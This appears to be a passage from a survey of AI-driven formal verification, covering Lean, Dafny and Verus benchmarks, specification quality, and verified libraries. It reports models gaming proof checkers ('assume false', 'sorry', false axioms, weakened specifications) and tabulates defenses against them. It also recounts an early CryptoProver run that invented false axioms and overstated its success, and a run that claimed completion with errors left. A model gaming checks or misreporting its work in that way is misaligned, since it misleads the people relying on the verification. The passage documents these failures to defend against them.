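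These are standalone artifacts, grade 2, though Armstrong's work comes close to a demonstrator because a mathematician used the tools on real research. The barrier to entry is now low. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, offers a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib.

Faithfulness is a fairly small problem when the goal is one famous theorem. Software confirmed that Anthropic's proof ends in Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The 29,500 intermediate theorems don't have to match anything in the literature, because the kernel checks that together they prove that statement.

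In a textbook or a collection of papers, every translated statement matters, but people have checked far fewer of them. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) points out that earlier whole-textbook projects, including the one by Gloeckle and colleagues, did only limited spot-checks beyond confirming that the translations compiled. In *Paper2Lean*, Liang (2026) reports that an automatic system turned 20 research papers on optimization into Lean projects. All 20 compiled with no gaps in the proofs, but the collection still needed human review and repairs to its meaning before release.

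Such a review is hardly possible for *Formal Papers*, the collection that Google DeepMind put online in December 2026. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Gemini 4 translated about 28,000 papers into nearly 240,000 Lean files. AI agents reviewed the translations, and the papers' authors have not yet been consulted. The records flag 1,109 cases where the translation does not match the paper; an error in either could be the cause. The collection's website warns that people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful.

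Errors are especially easy to miss in definitions. Mathlib lacks many concepts that current research uses, so an AI has to define them before it can state a theorem. Xena mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 formalization tasks from advanced sources. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and intermediate results.

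Two simple precautions help. Armstrong has the most important statements written first and then frozen, so that agents cannot make a theorem easier by rewording it. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that stops and asks the source paper's author whenever a statement has more than one reading. The author also decides on any repair that would change what the paper claims. This division of labor is sensible, but it requires an available author who knows what the statement was supposed to mean.

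Some Lean experts doubt that mass translation is worth much even when it is correct. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sphere-packing team threw away Gauss's code for the 8-dimensional proof because they found it harder to clean up than to replace. Mathematicians want a library they can build on, while a safety engineer may only need the proof to exist but will still have to read the definitions.

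### Specifications for programs

Two benchmarks from May 2025 test whether AI can write specifications in Lean. In *CLEVER* (2025), which has 161 problems, a model reads an English description of a function and writes a formal specification. It must then prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference specification that it did not see while writing. Finally, it writes the function and proves that the code meets the reference specification. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 problems and a less strict test. It checks whether a specification allows correct results and excludes incorrect ones, in practice mostly by using test cases.

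In the first results on CLEVER, the best systems got 3 of 161 specifications through the equivalence test and completed one problem from start to finish. On VERINA, the best model wrote acceptable specifications for about half of the problems. Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring, because a model can write a good specification and still fail to prove it equivalent to the reference specification, as CLEVER requires.

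In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested newer agents on CLEVER. Under the benchmark's rules, the best agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, got 67 specifications accepted and completed 59 problems. But it had written an arguably valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems. The agents themselves judged validity, and the researchers then inspected their judgments.

Most of the remaining gap came from flaws in the benchmark. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In 13 more cases, the description could reasonably be read differently from the reference.

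A common mistake was to write "and" where the meaning was "if … then". For a function that finds the largest item in a list, "if the list is nonempty, the result is its largest item" is a reasonable requirement. But "the list is nonempty and the result is its largest item" is impossible to meet when the list is empty. Equivalence proofs can hide such mistakes, because CLEVER's test counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one, however different they are.

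Trying to prove the code correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. Claude still proved programs correct against 34 of them, more often when the error had made the specification too weak. For small functions, AI agents may already write better specifications than the people who built the test, and a successful proof is poor evidence that a specification is right. The larger vericoding benchmark in the next section also contains weak specifications.

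### Lahiri's case for intent formalization

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software is finding out what users want. AI produces code faster than people can review it, and the code usually looks plausible. Verification tools could replace some of that review, but only after someone supplies a specification. Only the user can judge whether that specification is right, and the user may be unable to read it.

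Lahiri therefore proposes a range of formal descriptions to suit different needs. The lightest are individual tests, such as "for this input, return that output". The next level is conditions that a program checks as it runs, followed by logical specifications that a tool like Dafny can prove the program meets for every input. The most complete descriptions are written in special-purpose languages and have enough detail to generate the program.

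Specifications also need testing, and Lahiri recommends checking two properties. A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct results and *complete* if it rejects incorrect ones. One can estimate both without writing the program, by testing whether the specification accepts an input with its correct output and rejects the same input with an altered output.

The earlier example of a sorting program shows how this works. Its first specification required only ascending order:

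**A.** output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever i < j.

The empty list satisfies A, since it has no two items to be out of order. A natural repair is to add that the same values must occur in the input and the output:

**B.** A holds, and a value occurs in the output if and only if it occurs in the input.

This rules out the empty list for any nonempty input, but still allows a program to drop repeated items. The full requirement counts them:

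**C.** A holds, and every value occurs exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

Now take the input 2, 1, 2. All three specifications accept the correct output, 1, 2, 2. Four altered outputs expose the differences:

| Wrong output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 2, 3 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
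| 1, 2 | accepts | accepts | rejects |

A catches one of the four errors, B catches three and C catches all of them. Each "accepts" in the table is a counterexample showing that the specification doesn't describe sorting, and a person can understand it without reading any logic.

A solver can also look for such cases without a list of tests, by searching for one input and two different outputs that both satisfy the specification. For A, it might return the input 1 with the outputs "1" and "empty list". For C, it will find nothing, because a list of numbers has only one correct sorted order. But if the items are customer records sorted by surname, two people called Smith can appear in either order, and only the user knows whether that matters.

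Experts make the same kind of mistake. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two arrays. It required the result to contain only items that occur in both arrays, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", even though an empty result always satisfies it. Automated testing with altered outputs revealed the flaw, and replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed it.

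Counterexamples also make it easier to involve the user. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. At the most formal end of Lahiri's range, 3DGen translated the prose standards for 20 network data formats into a special-purpose language. A compiler then turns the translations into provably memory-safe code for reading those formats.

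The developer study used small benchmark problems, and the network parsers were standalone. Lahiri acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from self-contained functions. Real software has to handle simultaneous events and changing data, and developers spend most of their time modifying old code, where part of the intent is to leave everything else unchanged. TiCoder also has no basis for asking the user about a danger that every candidate program ignores, because its questions come from differences between the programs.

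### Safety specifications in use today

Specifications for AI agents are harder still, because they must describe actions and their consequences. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the bottleneck. Translations into formal languages were often well formed but wrong in meaning. On one benchmark, language models translated planning tasks into a standard language for actions and their effects, and only 25% to 34% of the translations were semantically correct. Newer models may score higher, since they have improved quickly on theorem statements. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main findings as very uncertain.

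The safety specifications that engineers rely on today are mostly at level 3 of the ladder in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. People write them by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express: a robot must not collide with anything, a drone must stay within a certain region, a medical device's software must never enter a forbidden state. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts helps, because nobody has a formal definition of a correctly recognized pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" can be written in terms of positions and speeds.

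Higher levels require much more. At level 4, a logical formula may contain neural networks that recognize concepts people cannot define, such as "pedestrian". Level 6 requires handwritten specifications of comprehensive safety properties, and level 7 requires a complete account of everything humans might want in any context. Nobody is close to level 7. People do not even agree on what counts as "harm", and a measurable substitute for it can fail once a capable system optimizes against it.

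Autoformalization could help soonest at Level 5, where AI writes a specification in separate parts and people audit every part. The CLEVER results suggest that current agents can write such parts for small functions. However, half of the specifications that people had written for that benchmark, and presumably checked, were wrong, so people auditing AI-written parts could also miss errors.

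## Verified code on benchmarks

Once a specification exists, an AI still has to write a program that meets it and prove that it does. In mid-2024, the best model could complete the proofs for about two thirds of a set of short, human-written programs. By the end of 2025, AI could write both the program and the proof for many small tasks, though far more often in Dafny than in Lean. In 2026, agents nearly solved most of the tests of single functions. These are all benchmark results (grade 1).

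### Verification and vericoding

Benchmarks for verified code differ in how much the AI has to write. In *verification*, the AI receives a program and its specification and writes only the proof. In *vericoding*, it receives a specification and writes both the program and the proof. Some benchmarks start from an English description, and the AI must write the specification too. *P³* (2026) classifies DafnyBench as verification and puts VERINA and CLEVER among those that start from English, though researchers often run those two with the specification supplied.

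A small example from Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, shows what the proof consists of. A program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. It keeps a counter i and a running total s, both starting at 0, and on each pass it raises i by 1 and adds i to s. The specification requires the final total to be n(n + 1)/2. The hint that Dafny needs here is a *loop invariant*, a fact that stays true on every pass: s = i(i + 1)/2. Dafny then checks that the invariant holds at the start, where both sides are 0, and that each pass preserves it, since

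i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.

When the loop ends, i equals n and the invariant turns into the specification.

In a verification benchmark, the AI has to restore the deleted loop invariant. In vericoding, the AI also writes the program, so it could drop the loop and return n(n + 1)/2 directly, which needs no invariant. Vericoding is more work, but the AI can choose a program that is easy to prove correct.

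### The vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They come from older verification benchmarks, Python programming problems and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Language models translated many of them from one language to another. After checks on compilation, formatting and quality, 10,868 remained.

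The procedure is simple:

1. The model receives a file with definitions, a specification, and gaps for the program, the proof and any helper functions.
2. It returns text for each gap, and a script inserts the text into the file.
3. The script searches the new text for known ways of bypassing the proof.
4. Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the whole file.
5. If either check fails, the model gets the error messages and its failed file, and tries again.

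A model usually had five attempts. It had ten on a set of 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, which matters in cryptography. One of these tasks is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first. The specification defines the value of a list as follows:

value(empty list) = 0

value(x followed by rest) = x + 2 · value(rest)

The program must return a list of 0s and 1s that represents the sum of the two inputs. For the inputs 1, 1 (three) and 1 (one), the lists 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 0 are both correct because the specification allows extra zeros at the end.

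The obvious program adds digit by digit and carries, as children learn to do on paper. To prove it correct, the model has to find an invariant. Let r be the value of the output after i digits, c the carry, and A and B the values of the first i digits of the two inputs. Then

r + 2ⁱ · c = A + B.

For the next two digits x and y, the program picks an output digit d and a new carry c′ so that x + y + c = d + 2c′. The left side of the invariant becomes r + 2ⁱ(d + 2c′), which equals r + 2ⁱ(x + y + c). Both sides therefore grow by 2ⁱ(x + y), so the invariant still holds. After the last digit, the program appends the final carry, and the invariant implies the specification.

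The large-number tasks are easy for a person with some training, but they were hard for the models of 2025. The best of those models solved 25.8% of the tasks in Dafny, 3.2% in Verus and 12.9% in Lean.

A model can also avoid carrying by converting both lists to ordinary numbers with the value function, adding them, and converting the sum back into a list. Such a program would be correct, but it uses existing addition instead of implementing it. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent this in Dafny and Verus by making such functions available only inside proofs, but in Lean a program can run them. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, reproduces an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 that uses this method on a closely related task.

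The results for the whole benchmark were:

| Tasks | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% |
| Verus | 44.3% | GPT-5, 30.9% |
| Lean, without FVAPPS | 26.8% | GPT-5, 17.9% |
| FVAPPS (Lean) | 41.8% | GPT-5, 38.0% |

FVAPPS is an earlier set of Python programming problems for which language models wrote Lean specifications. It supplies 4,006 of the Lean tasks that passed the checks. Bursuc and colleagues report it separately because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions.

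The widely quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the middle column, which counts a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. Combining results this way is meaningful because the verifier identifies the successful programs, so nobody has to know beforehand which answers are right. A user who paid for all nine models could have solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, compared with 67.5% for the best single model.

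Models did better on verification alone. DafnyBench consists of 782 Dafny programs with the invariants and other hints removed. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, solved 68%. Bursuc and colleagues reran the test and found that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89%, and that the models together solved 96.8%.

These results provide little evidence about large programs. Most of the vericoding tasks concern one function and have solutions of under 100 lines, and success fell as solutions got longer. Bursuc and colleagues also read five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones, so roughly a quarter solved a different task from the one intended.

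### How models cheat a proof checker

All of these tools let users assume a fact or leave a proof unfinished, which people need to do while they work. A model can use the same features to clear errors without completing the proof. In Dafny, for example, it can insert the line `assume false`. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Dafny will then confirm that the program meets any specification.

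Bursuc and colleagues, Breen and colleagues and Yao all check for tricks of this kind:

| Trick | Why the tool reports success | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Assume something false | A contradiction implies everything | Forbid assumptions in the model's text |
| Leave a gap, marked `sorry` or `admit` in Lean | The file still compiles | Reject any proof that contains a gap |
| Declare a new axiom, or mark code for the verifier to skip | The tool takes the claim on trust | Allow only standard axioms and forbid the markers |
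| Change a requirement to "true" | Every program meets it | Compare the specification with the original |
| Redefine a term that the specification uses | The wording is the same but requires less | Protect the definitions, and have a second model review the file |

Bursuc and colleagues also prepared for a subtler trick, in which a model opens a comment in one gap and closes it in a later one to comment out the specification in between, but no model tried it.

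These defenses are stronger in Lean than in Dafny. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and an unfinished proof shows up in that list. For Dafny, Breen and colleagues search the text for forbidden constructs and then ask a language model to look for anything else suspicious. A construct that should be forbidden can still get through if it isn't among the search terms and the model misses it.

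### AlgoVeri and the gap between 82% and 40%

The vericoding benchmark is a poor guide to which language suits AI best, because the tasks differ between languages. A success in one language might show only that a program never reads past the end of an array, while in another it might show that the program is fully correct. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) compares the languages more fairly. For each of 77 textbook algorithms, experts wrote the same requirements in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

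AlgoVeri adds a test in which a language model checks whether each verified program implements the named algorithm, because a program can meet the specification for sorting with a different method from the one requested. This test also catches programs that bypassed the proof.

| Model | Result | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | Verified | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
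| | Verified and passed the filter | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | Verified | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| | Verified and passed the filter | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny is the easiest language for both models, even when the requirements are identical. Its solver handles many routine steps, whereas Verus programs must deal with memory details and Lean proofs must spell out more of the argument. Whether Verus or Lean is harder depends on the model.

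Much of the difference between Gemini 3 Flash's 40.3% in Dafny and the 82% from five months earlier comes from the scoring. The 82% combines results from nine models, and the best single model scored 67.5%. The 40.3% excludes programs that Dafny accepted but the filter rejected. Some of those programs had bypassed the proof, and the vericoding benchmark would also have rejected them, so the comparable figure for Gemini is between 40.3% and 55.8%.

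The rest of the gap probably reflects harder problems, especially since Gemini was a newer model and had more chances to repair its work. Zhao and colleagues chose algorithms whose correctness depends on a whole data structure, while many tasks in the vericoding benchmark need only local reasoning. A red-black tree, for example, stores items in order and colors its nodes red or black to stay balanced. Proving that one local rearrangement keeps the items in order is fairly easy. To verify the insertion of a new item, a model must also prove that every path down the tree still has the same number of black nodes.

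### Agents that learn from their errors

Zhao and colleagues concluded that vericoding was far from solved. Within months, agents with more time and better tools had much higher scores.

The clearest evidence comes from Yao, who reran 423 of the vericoding benchmark's Lean tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them under the original procedure with its reasoning mode off, barely more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved in 2025. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's library. It solved 60.3% with up to 10 model calls per task and 95.0% with up to 50. The nine models of 2025 had together solved about 31% of the same tasks.

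GPT-5.4 had solved only 20 of the 62 large-number tasks after 20 calls, but 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. Yao suggests that the model may stick with its first strategy for a while before trying a better one. More calls helped weaker models much less. With the same 50 calls, GPT-5.4 mini solved 57% of the 423 tasks and Gemini 3 Flash solved 38%.

Yao overstates the result by calling the benchmark effectively saturated. The 423 tasks are less than 7% of the Lean tasks that passed the quality checks, and Yao chose them because their specifications were better. The rerun left out 603 tasks based on the NumPy library. Those tasks use a newer feature of Lean, and the nine earlier models together had solved only 7.6% of them.

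Results on competition problems have changed even faster. *WybeCoder* (March 2026) still found that AI-written programs soon passed nearly all of their tests, while proofs came much more slowly. VeriContest, a set of competitive-programming problems in Rust published that May, showed the same gap. GPT-5.5 wrote a working program on the first attempt for 92% of the problems, but when given a program and a specification, it produced an acceptable Verus proof for only 14%.

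By October, an AI had proved every program in the set correct. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues at the company Asymptotic translated the 1,007 Rust programs and their specifications into Lean (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. For a program that reverses the digits of a number, the model found essentially the same invariant as the human-reviewed Verus proof, which it had not been shown.

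The proofs are about the translated programs, so the guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the translation. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs always matched those of the original Rust. They tested 658 of the translated specifications automatically and relied on agents to review the rest, though many of those reviews covered only samples. They found no weakened specifications.

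A smaller experiment helps separate the effects of a better model and of feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 (36%) on the first attempt, compared with GPT-5.5's 14% on the full set. With up to 10 attempts and the error messages, it solved 49. Both the model and the feedback seem to have mattered, although the Verus proofs had been public for months and the model may have seen them in training. That is less of a concern for the Lean proofs, because none had existed before.

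Small models are catching up too. On ten theorems from the Lean run, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort for about 50 cents per theorem.

### Which tests are nearly solved

*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that builds a program and its proof together in small steps, and compares it with ordinary coding agents. On VERINA, with the specification supplied, Codex solved 136 of 189 tasks, Claude Code 149 and the new system 176. Yao's simpler agent did slightly better than the new system.

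| Benchmark | What the AI writes | Earlier result | Newest result | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proof | 68%, June 2024 | 92.7%, June 2026 (Breen and colleagues) | Nearly solved |
| VERINA | Program and proof | 15.3% for the best single model, September 2025 | 96.3%, May 2026 (Yao) | Nearly solved |
| CLEVER | Program and proof | 14 of 161, May 2025 | 72 of 78 tasks with sound specifications, May 2026 (Sosso and colleagues) | Nearly solved |
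| AlgoVeri, Dafny only | Program and proof | 40.3%, February 2026 | 65 of 77, or 84%, May 2026 (Agarwal and colleagues) | Close |
| VeriContest | Proof | 14%, May 2026 | 100%, October 2026 (Serbanuta and colleagues) | Solved, in Lean |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 report that found errors in 10% of VERINA's specifications, or about 19 tasks. Yao's agent failed on only 7 tasks, so unless someone had fixed the errors by then, it must have proved at least 12 programs correct against faulty specifications. For AlgoVeri, Agarwal and colleagues describe success as acceptance by Dafny, so Gemini's 55.8% before the filter is probably the fairer starting point.

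CLEVER has the opposite problem, because a perfect score is out of reach. It contains the 80 faulty specifications described earlier, and two of its tasks depend on open mathematical conjectures, one of them the Collatz conjecture. For 158 of the 161 tasks, at least one of the three agents that Sosso and colleagues tested produced a proved program when working from its own specification.

These tests no longer distinguish between the best systems, so researchers have begun to compete on cost. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCo-Prover, which uses cheap automation for routine steps and expensive reasoning only for the few steps that need it. In October it reached 100% on two of five Lean benchmarks when the programs were supplied, and cost up to 31% less than the strongest rival. It solved 60.5% of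 the tasks in Vero, which come from whole software repositories.

### Harder problems, slow programs and missing theorems

Two other tests were still far from solved when researchers last reported scores. The first is LCB-Pro-Dafny, which Breen and colleagues built from 250 competition problems. The AI has to find an algorithm as well as a proof. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of the problems in a single attempt, and the AxDafny agent solved 56.4% in up to 20 attempts. The agent solved 28% of the 50 hardest problems. These results date from June 2026, before the models that solved VeriContest, so they may understate what AI can do now.

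Breen and colleagues also ran the agent's verified programs on the original competition tests. Only 32 of the 75 programs for easy problems passed, and only 6 of the 52 for medium problems. The rest ran out of time or memory; none gave a wrong answer. This was partly because Dafny code compiled to Python runs slowly, and partly because the specifications did not limit running time. An agent that only has to satisfy the verifier will tend to choose a simple program over a fast one. For a safety monitor that must respond within milliseconds, the specification would have to include the time limit.

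The second unsolved test is Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench*, in which an agent receives a Python program and has to write a Lean version, state what the program should do and prove that it does. Many of its 884 tasks are about security. In one, a program copies data into a space of fixed size, and the key theorem is that copying succeeds only if the data fit. An agent can easily miss that theorem and prove something less useful.

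The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, scored 0.29 out of 1. All its files compiled, but its theorems covered only about 10% of what the reference files required, and no agent covered more than 16%. The true figures may be higher, since a language model does the grading and CLEVER showed that comparing specifications with a single reference can undervalue good ones. Even so, the low coverage fits Lahiri's view that working out what a program should do is the main obstacle.

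## Verified code in whole systems

Most of the tests in the previous section involve one function at a time. Real software consists of many functions that share data, run at the same time, rely on other people's code and keep changing. By 2024 specialists had verified a few systems of this kind, after years of work on each. By the end of 2025 researchers had begun to test AI on proofs from whole repositories, the files that make up a software project. In 2026 AI agents wrote the internal proofs for a cryptographic library used in the messaging app Signal in about half a day. AI also rewrote far larger programs that year, without proving anything about them.

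### What changes at the scale of a system

Functions in a system share data, so a proof about one function can depend on what all the others do. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank ledger with functions that create an account, check whether it exists and read its balance. One specification requires that a newly created account have a balance of 0. Suppose the ledger is a list, and the proof relies on the invariant that no account appears in it twice. Every function that changes the ledger must then preserve that invariant. If a programmer adds a function that merges two ledgers and creates duplicates, proofs can fail in files the programmer never opened.

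Concurrency makes verification harder because operations that are correct on their own can go wrong when they run together. If an account holds $100 and two withdrawals of $80 run at once, each can check the balance, find enough money and go ahead. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a proof has to cover all of them. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, almost entirely omit concurrency and shared memory that programs can change.

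A system also depends on libraries, a compiler and hardware. Engineers can rarely verify all of these, so they assume that some work correctly. When someone changes the code or upgrades the verification tool, proofs that used to pass may need repair.

### Verified systems before AI

The seL4 operating-system kernel keeps programs isolated from one another. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that it has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly, with roughly 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof. There are about 23 lines of proof for every line of C, though engineers have extended the proofs over the years to cover more properties. Tu, Zhao and colleagues report in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) that verifying seL4 took 22 person-years. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took 6 person-years and 100,000 lines of Rocq.

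The seL4 proof works by *refinement*. One layer of a design refines the layer above it if it can do only what that layer allows. The engineers wrote an abstract specification of the kernel and a more detailed, executable one. They proved that the C code refines the detailed specification and that the detailed specification refines the abstract one, so the C code can't do anything the abstract specification rules out. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

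DARPA's HACMS program (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) tested this kind of software against attackers. Its engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including the unmanned helicopter mentioned in the first section, and verified the most critical components. In one exercise, professional hackers started with control of the part of the helicopter's computer that ran a camera, but could not reach the flight controls. The rest of the software did not need a proof because the verified kernel kept it isolated.

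HACMS showed that verification could stop real attackers, but the process was too expensive for most projects. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple suggested that AI might make it faster and cheaper, and proposed a verified firewall as a test.

### Tests at repository scale

In September 2025, *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* introduced RVBench, the first benchmark of proofs from whole Verus projects. In RVBench and the repository-scale benchmarks that soon followed, people supplied the program and the AI wrote only the proofs.

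Vero, from August 2026, also requires the AI to write the program. It has 43 Lean projects based on real repositories, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent solves a project only if it proves every specification. The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects, and ten were not solved by any agent.

All-or-nothing scoring is demanding because the average project has 63 specifications. An agent that proved each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the rest, would complete such a project only 53% of the time, and at 95% only 4% of the time. In practice, failures cluster, and Ye and colleagues found them mostly in specifications about invariants that span several modules, protocol consistency, and project-specific mathematics. Agents tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of first building the shared library of intermediate results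 they needed.

Being allowed to write the program helped agents on easier projects, where they could choose a simple algorithm that was easy to verify. On harder projects, their rewrites broke proofs elsewhere in the repository.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) starts from 500 real bug reports and feature requests for Python projects. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it computed the plot's boundaries from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires every point to lie inside the boundaries and each side to touch at least one point.

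Verifying everything that a fix calls would be impractical, so SWE-Proof describes each unchanged function with an axiom. For Matplotlib, the axiom is that a certain function returns all the original points, in order. An axiom may describe less than the function guarantees, which makes it a sound overapproximation, but it must be true. A program therefore tests it against the real function on many inputs, and AI auditors try to refute it. These checks can catch a false axiom but cannot prove one true.

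Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the issues unaided and 95% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than unaided. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some other input.

Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the AI-written specifications passed an audit. But they also report failure rates of 51% for resolved issues and 92% for unresolved issues, which would put the overall pass rate below half. By either count, many specifications failed, usually because they constrained only part of the required behavior.

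### Cryptographic libraries

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested AI on software that people already use. Their system, CryptoProver, verifies Rust code with Verus. They applied it mainly to curve25519-dalek, a library for elliptic-curve cryptography.

People supplied the contracts stating what the library's public functions must do. They also supplied the proof's foundations, which were definitions, arithmetic facts and 48 axioms assumed without proof. The AI wrote the rest: internal specifications, intermediate results and their proofs.

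This arrangement limits the harm a bad internal specification can do. If the AI writes one that is too weak, the proofs of the public contracts that rely on it will fail, and if it writes a false one, it can't prove it. Either mistake shows up when Verus checks the whole library, provided that the AI can't tamper with the top or bottom layer.

An early version of CryptoProver tampered with the bottom layer. Its prompt told it not to add axioms or break other modules, but no program enforced these rules. CryptoProver reported success on 97.1% of the library, but a human audit then found 11 proofs that relied on invented axioms. Ten of the axioms were false, including one stating that any sequence of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. In five other cases, the AI completed a proof but broke proofs in neighboring modules.

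Every invention that Sun and colleagues traced came from a long session in which the AI kept rereading its own growing record. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 results for $45. The final system restarts sessions often and runs eight automatic checks that reject new axioms, changed specifications and attempts to recover the human proof from the project's history.

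With these checks, CryptoProver verified the library without changing its executable code. The same model without the checks cost more than twice as much to run and reported that it had finished when seven errors remained.

CryptoProver also verified a previously unverified implementation of ChaCha20, a widely used encryption method, against a formal version of the published standard. The proof doesn't cover the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

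### Compression, kernels, protocols and cloud services

The best-known example outside cryptography is lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude wrote the program, ran it on zlib's existing tests and proved its main properties, with little human guidance. The central theorem is that

decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d

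for every compression level ℓ and all data d smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes). The size limit was an artifact of how Claude built the proof. A later version of the theorem, in slides from Lean (2026), lets the user choose the limit.

This theorem is a weak specification on its own, because two functions that compress nothing and return their input unchanged also satisfy it. The evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib comes mostly from the tests. De Moura notes that a faster version was still unfinished in February 2026.

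In operating systems, AI has so far written a smaller share of the proof. *KVerus* (2026) reports that its AI system verified 23 previously unverified functions in CortenMM, the memory manager of the Asterinas kernel. The AI system succeeded 51% of the time on benchmarks made from whole repositories.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The collection includes software for virtual private networks, a client for the web's main encryption protocol, and a certificate authority that uses post-quantum cryptography.

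Cloud services offer the clearest case of a guarantee in regular use. Amazon's cloud division verified Cedar, its engine for deciding who may access what, and de Moura lists Cedar among the production uses of Lean. This work is grade 4, but engineers began it before AI could write proofs of this kind.

| Software | Size of the proof | What people supplied | Time and AI cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
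| curve25519-dalek | 196 AI-written proof functions, 2,031 checks passed | Code, public contracts, trusted facts and the order of work | 11.4 hours, $467 | Sun and colleagues |
| ChaCha20 | 13 verified items | Code and a formal version of the standard | 15 minutes, $4 | Sun and colleagues |
| lean-zip | 32,000 lines | Little guidance | About a week | AI Engineer (2026) |
| CortenMM | 1,387 AI-written lines, 21% of the total | Code and most of the proof | — | *KVerus* |

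All four are standalone artifacts (grade 2), though the CortenMM work comes close to a demonstrator. Signal uses curve25519-dalek, but it adopted the library without the proof, so the proof is not grade 4.

### Where the remaining bugs are

In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack lean-zip for a weekend without telling it that the code had been verified, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to look for crashes. In about 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is weaker evidence for the theorems than it seems, because Lean's ordinary safety checks prevent most memory errors even in unverified programs.

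The agent did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems. It used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte archive with a stated size of exabytes made the program run out of memory.

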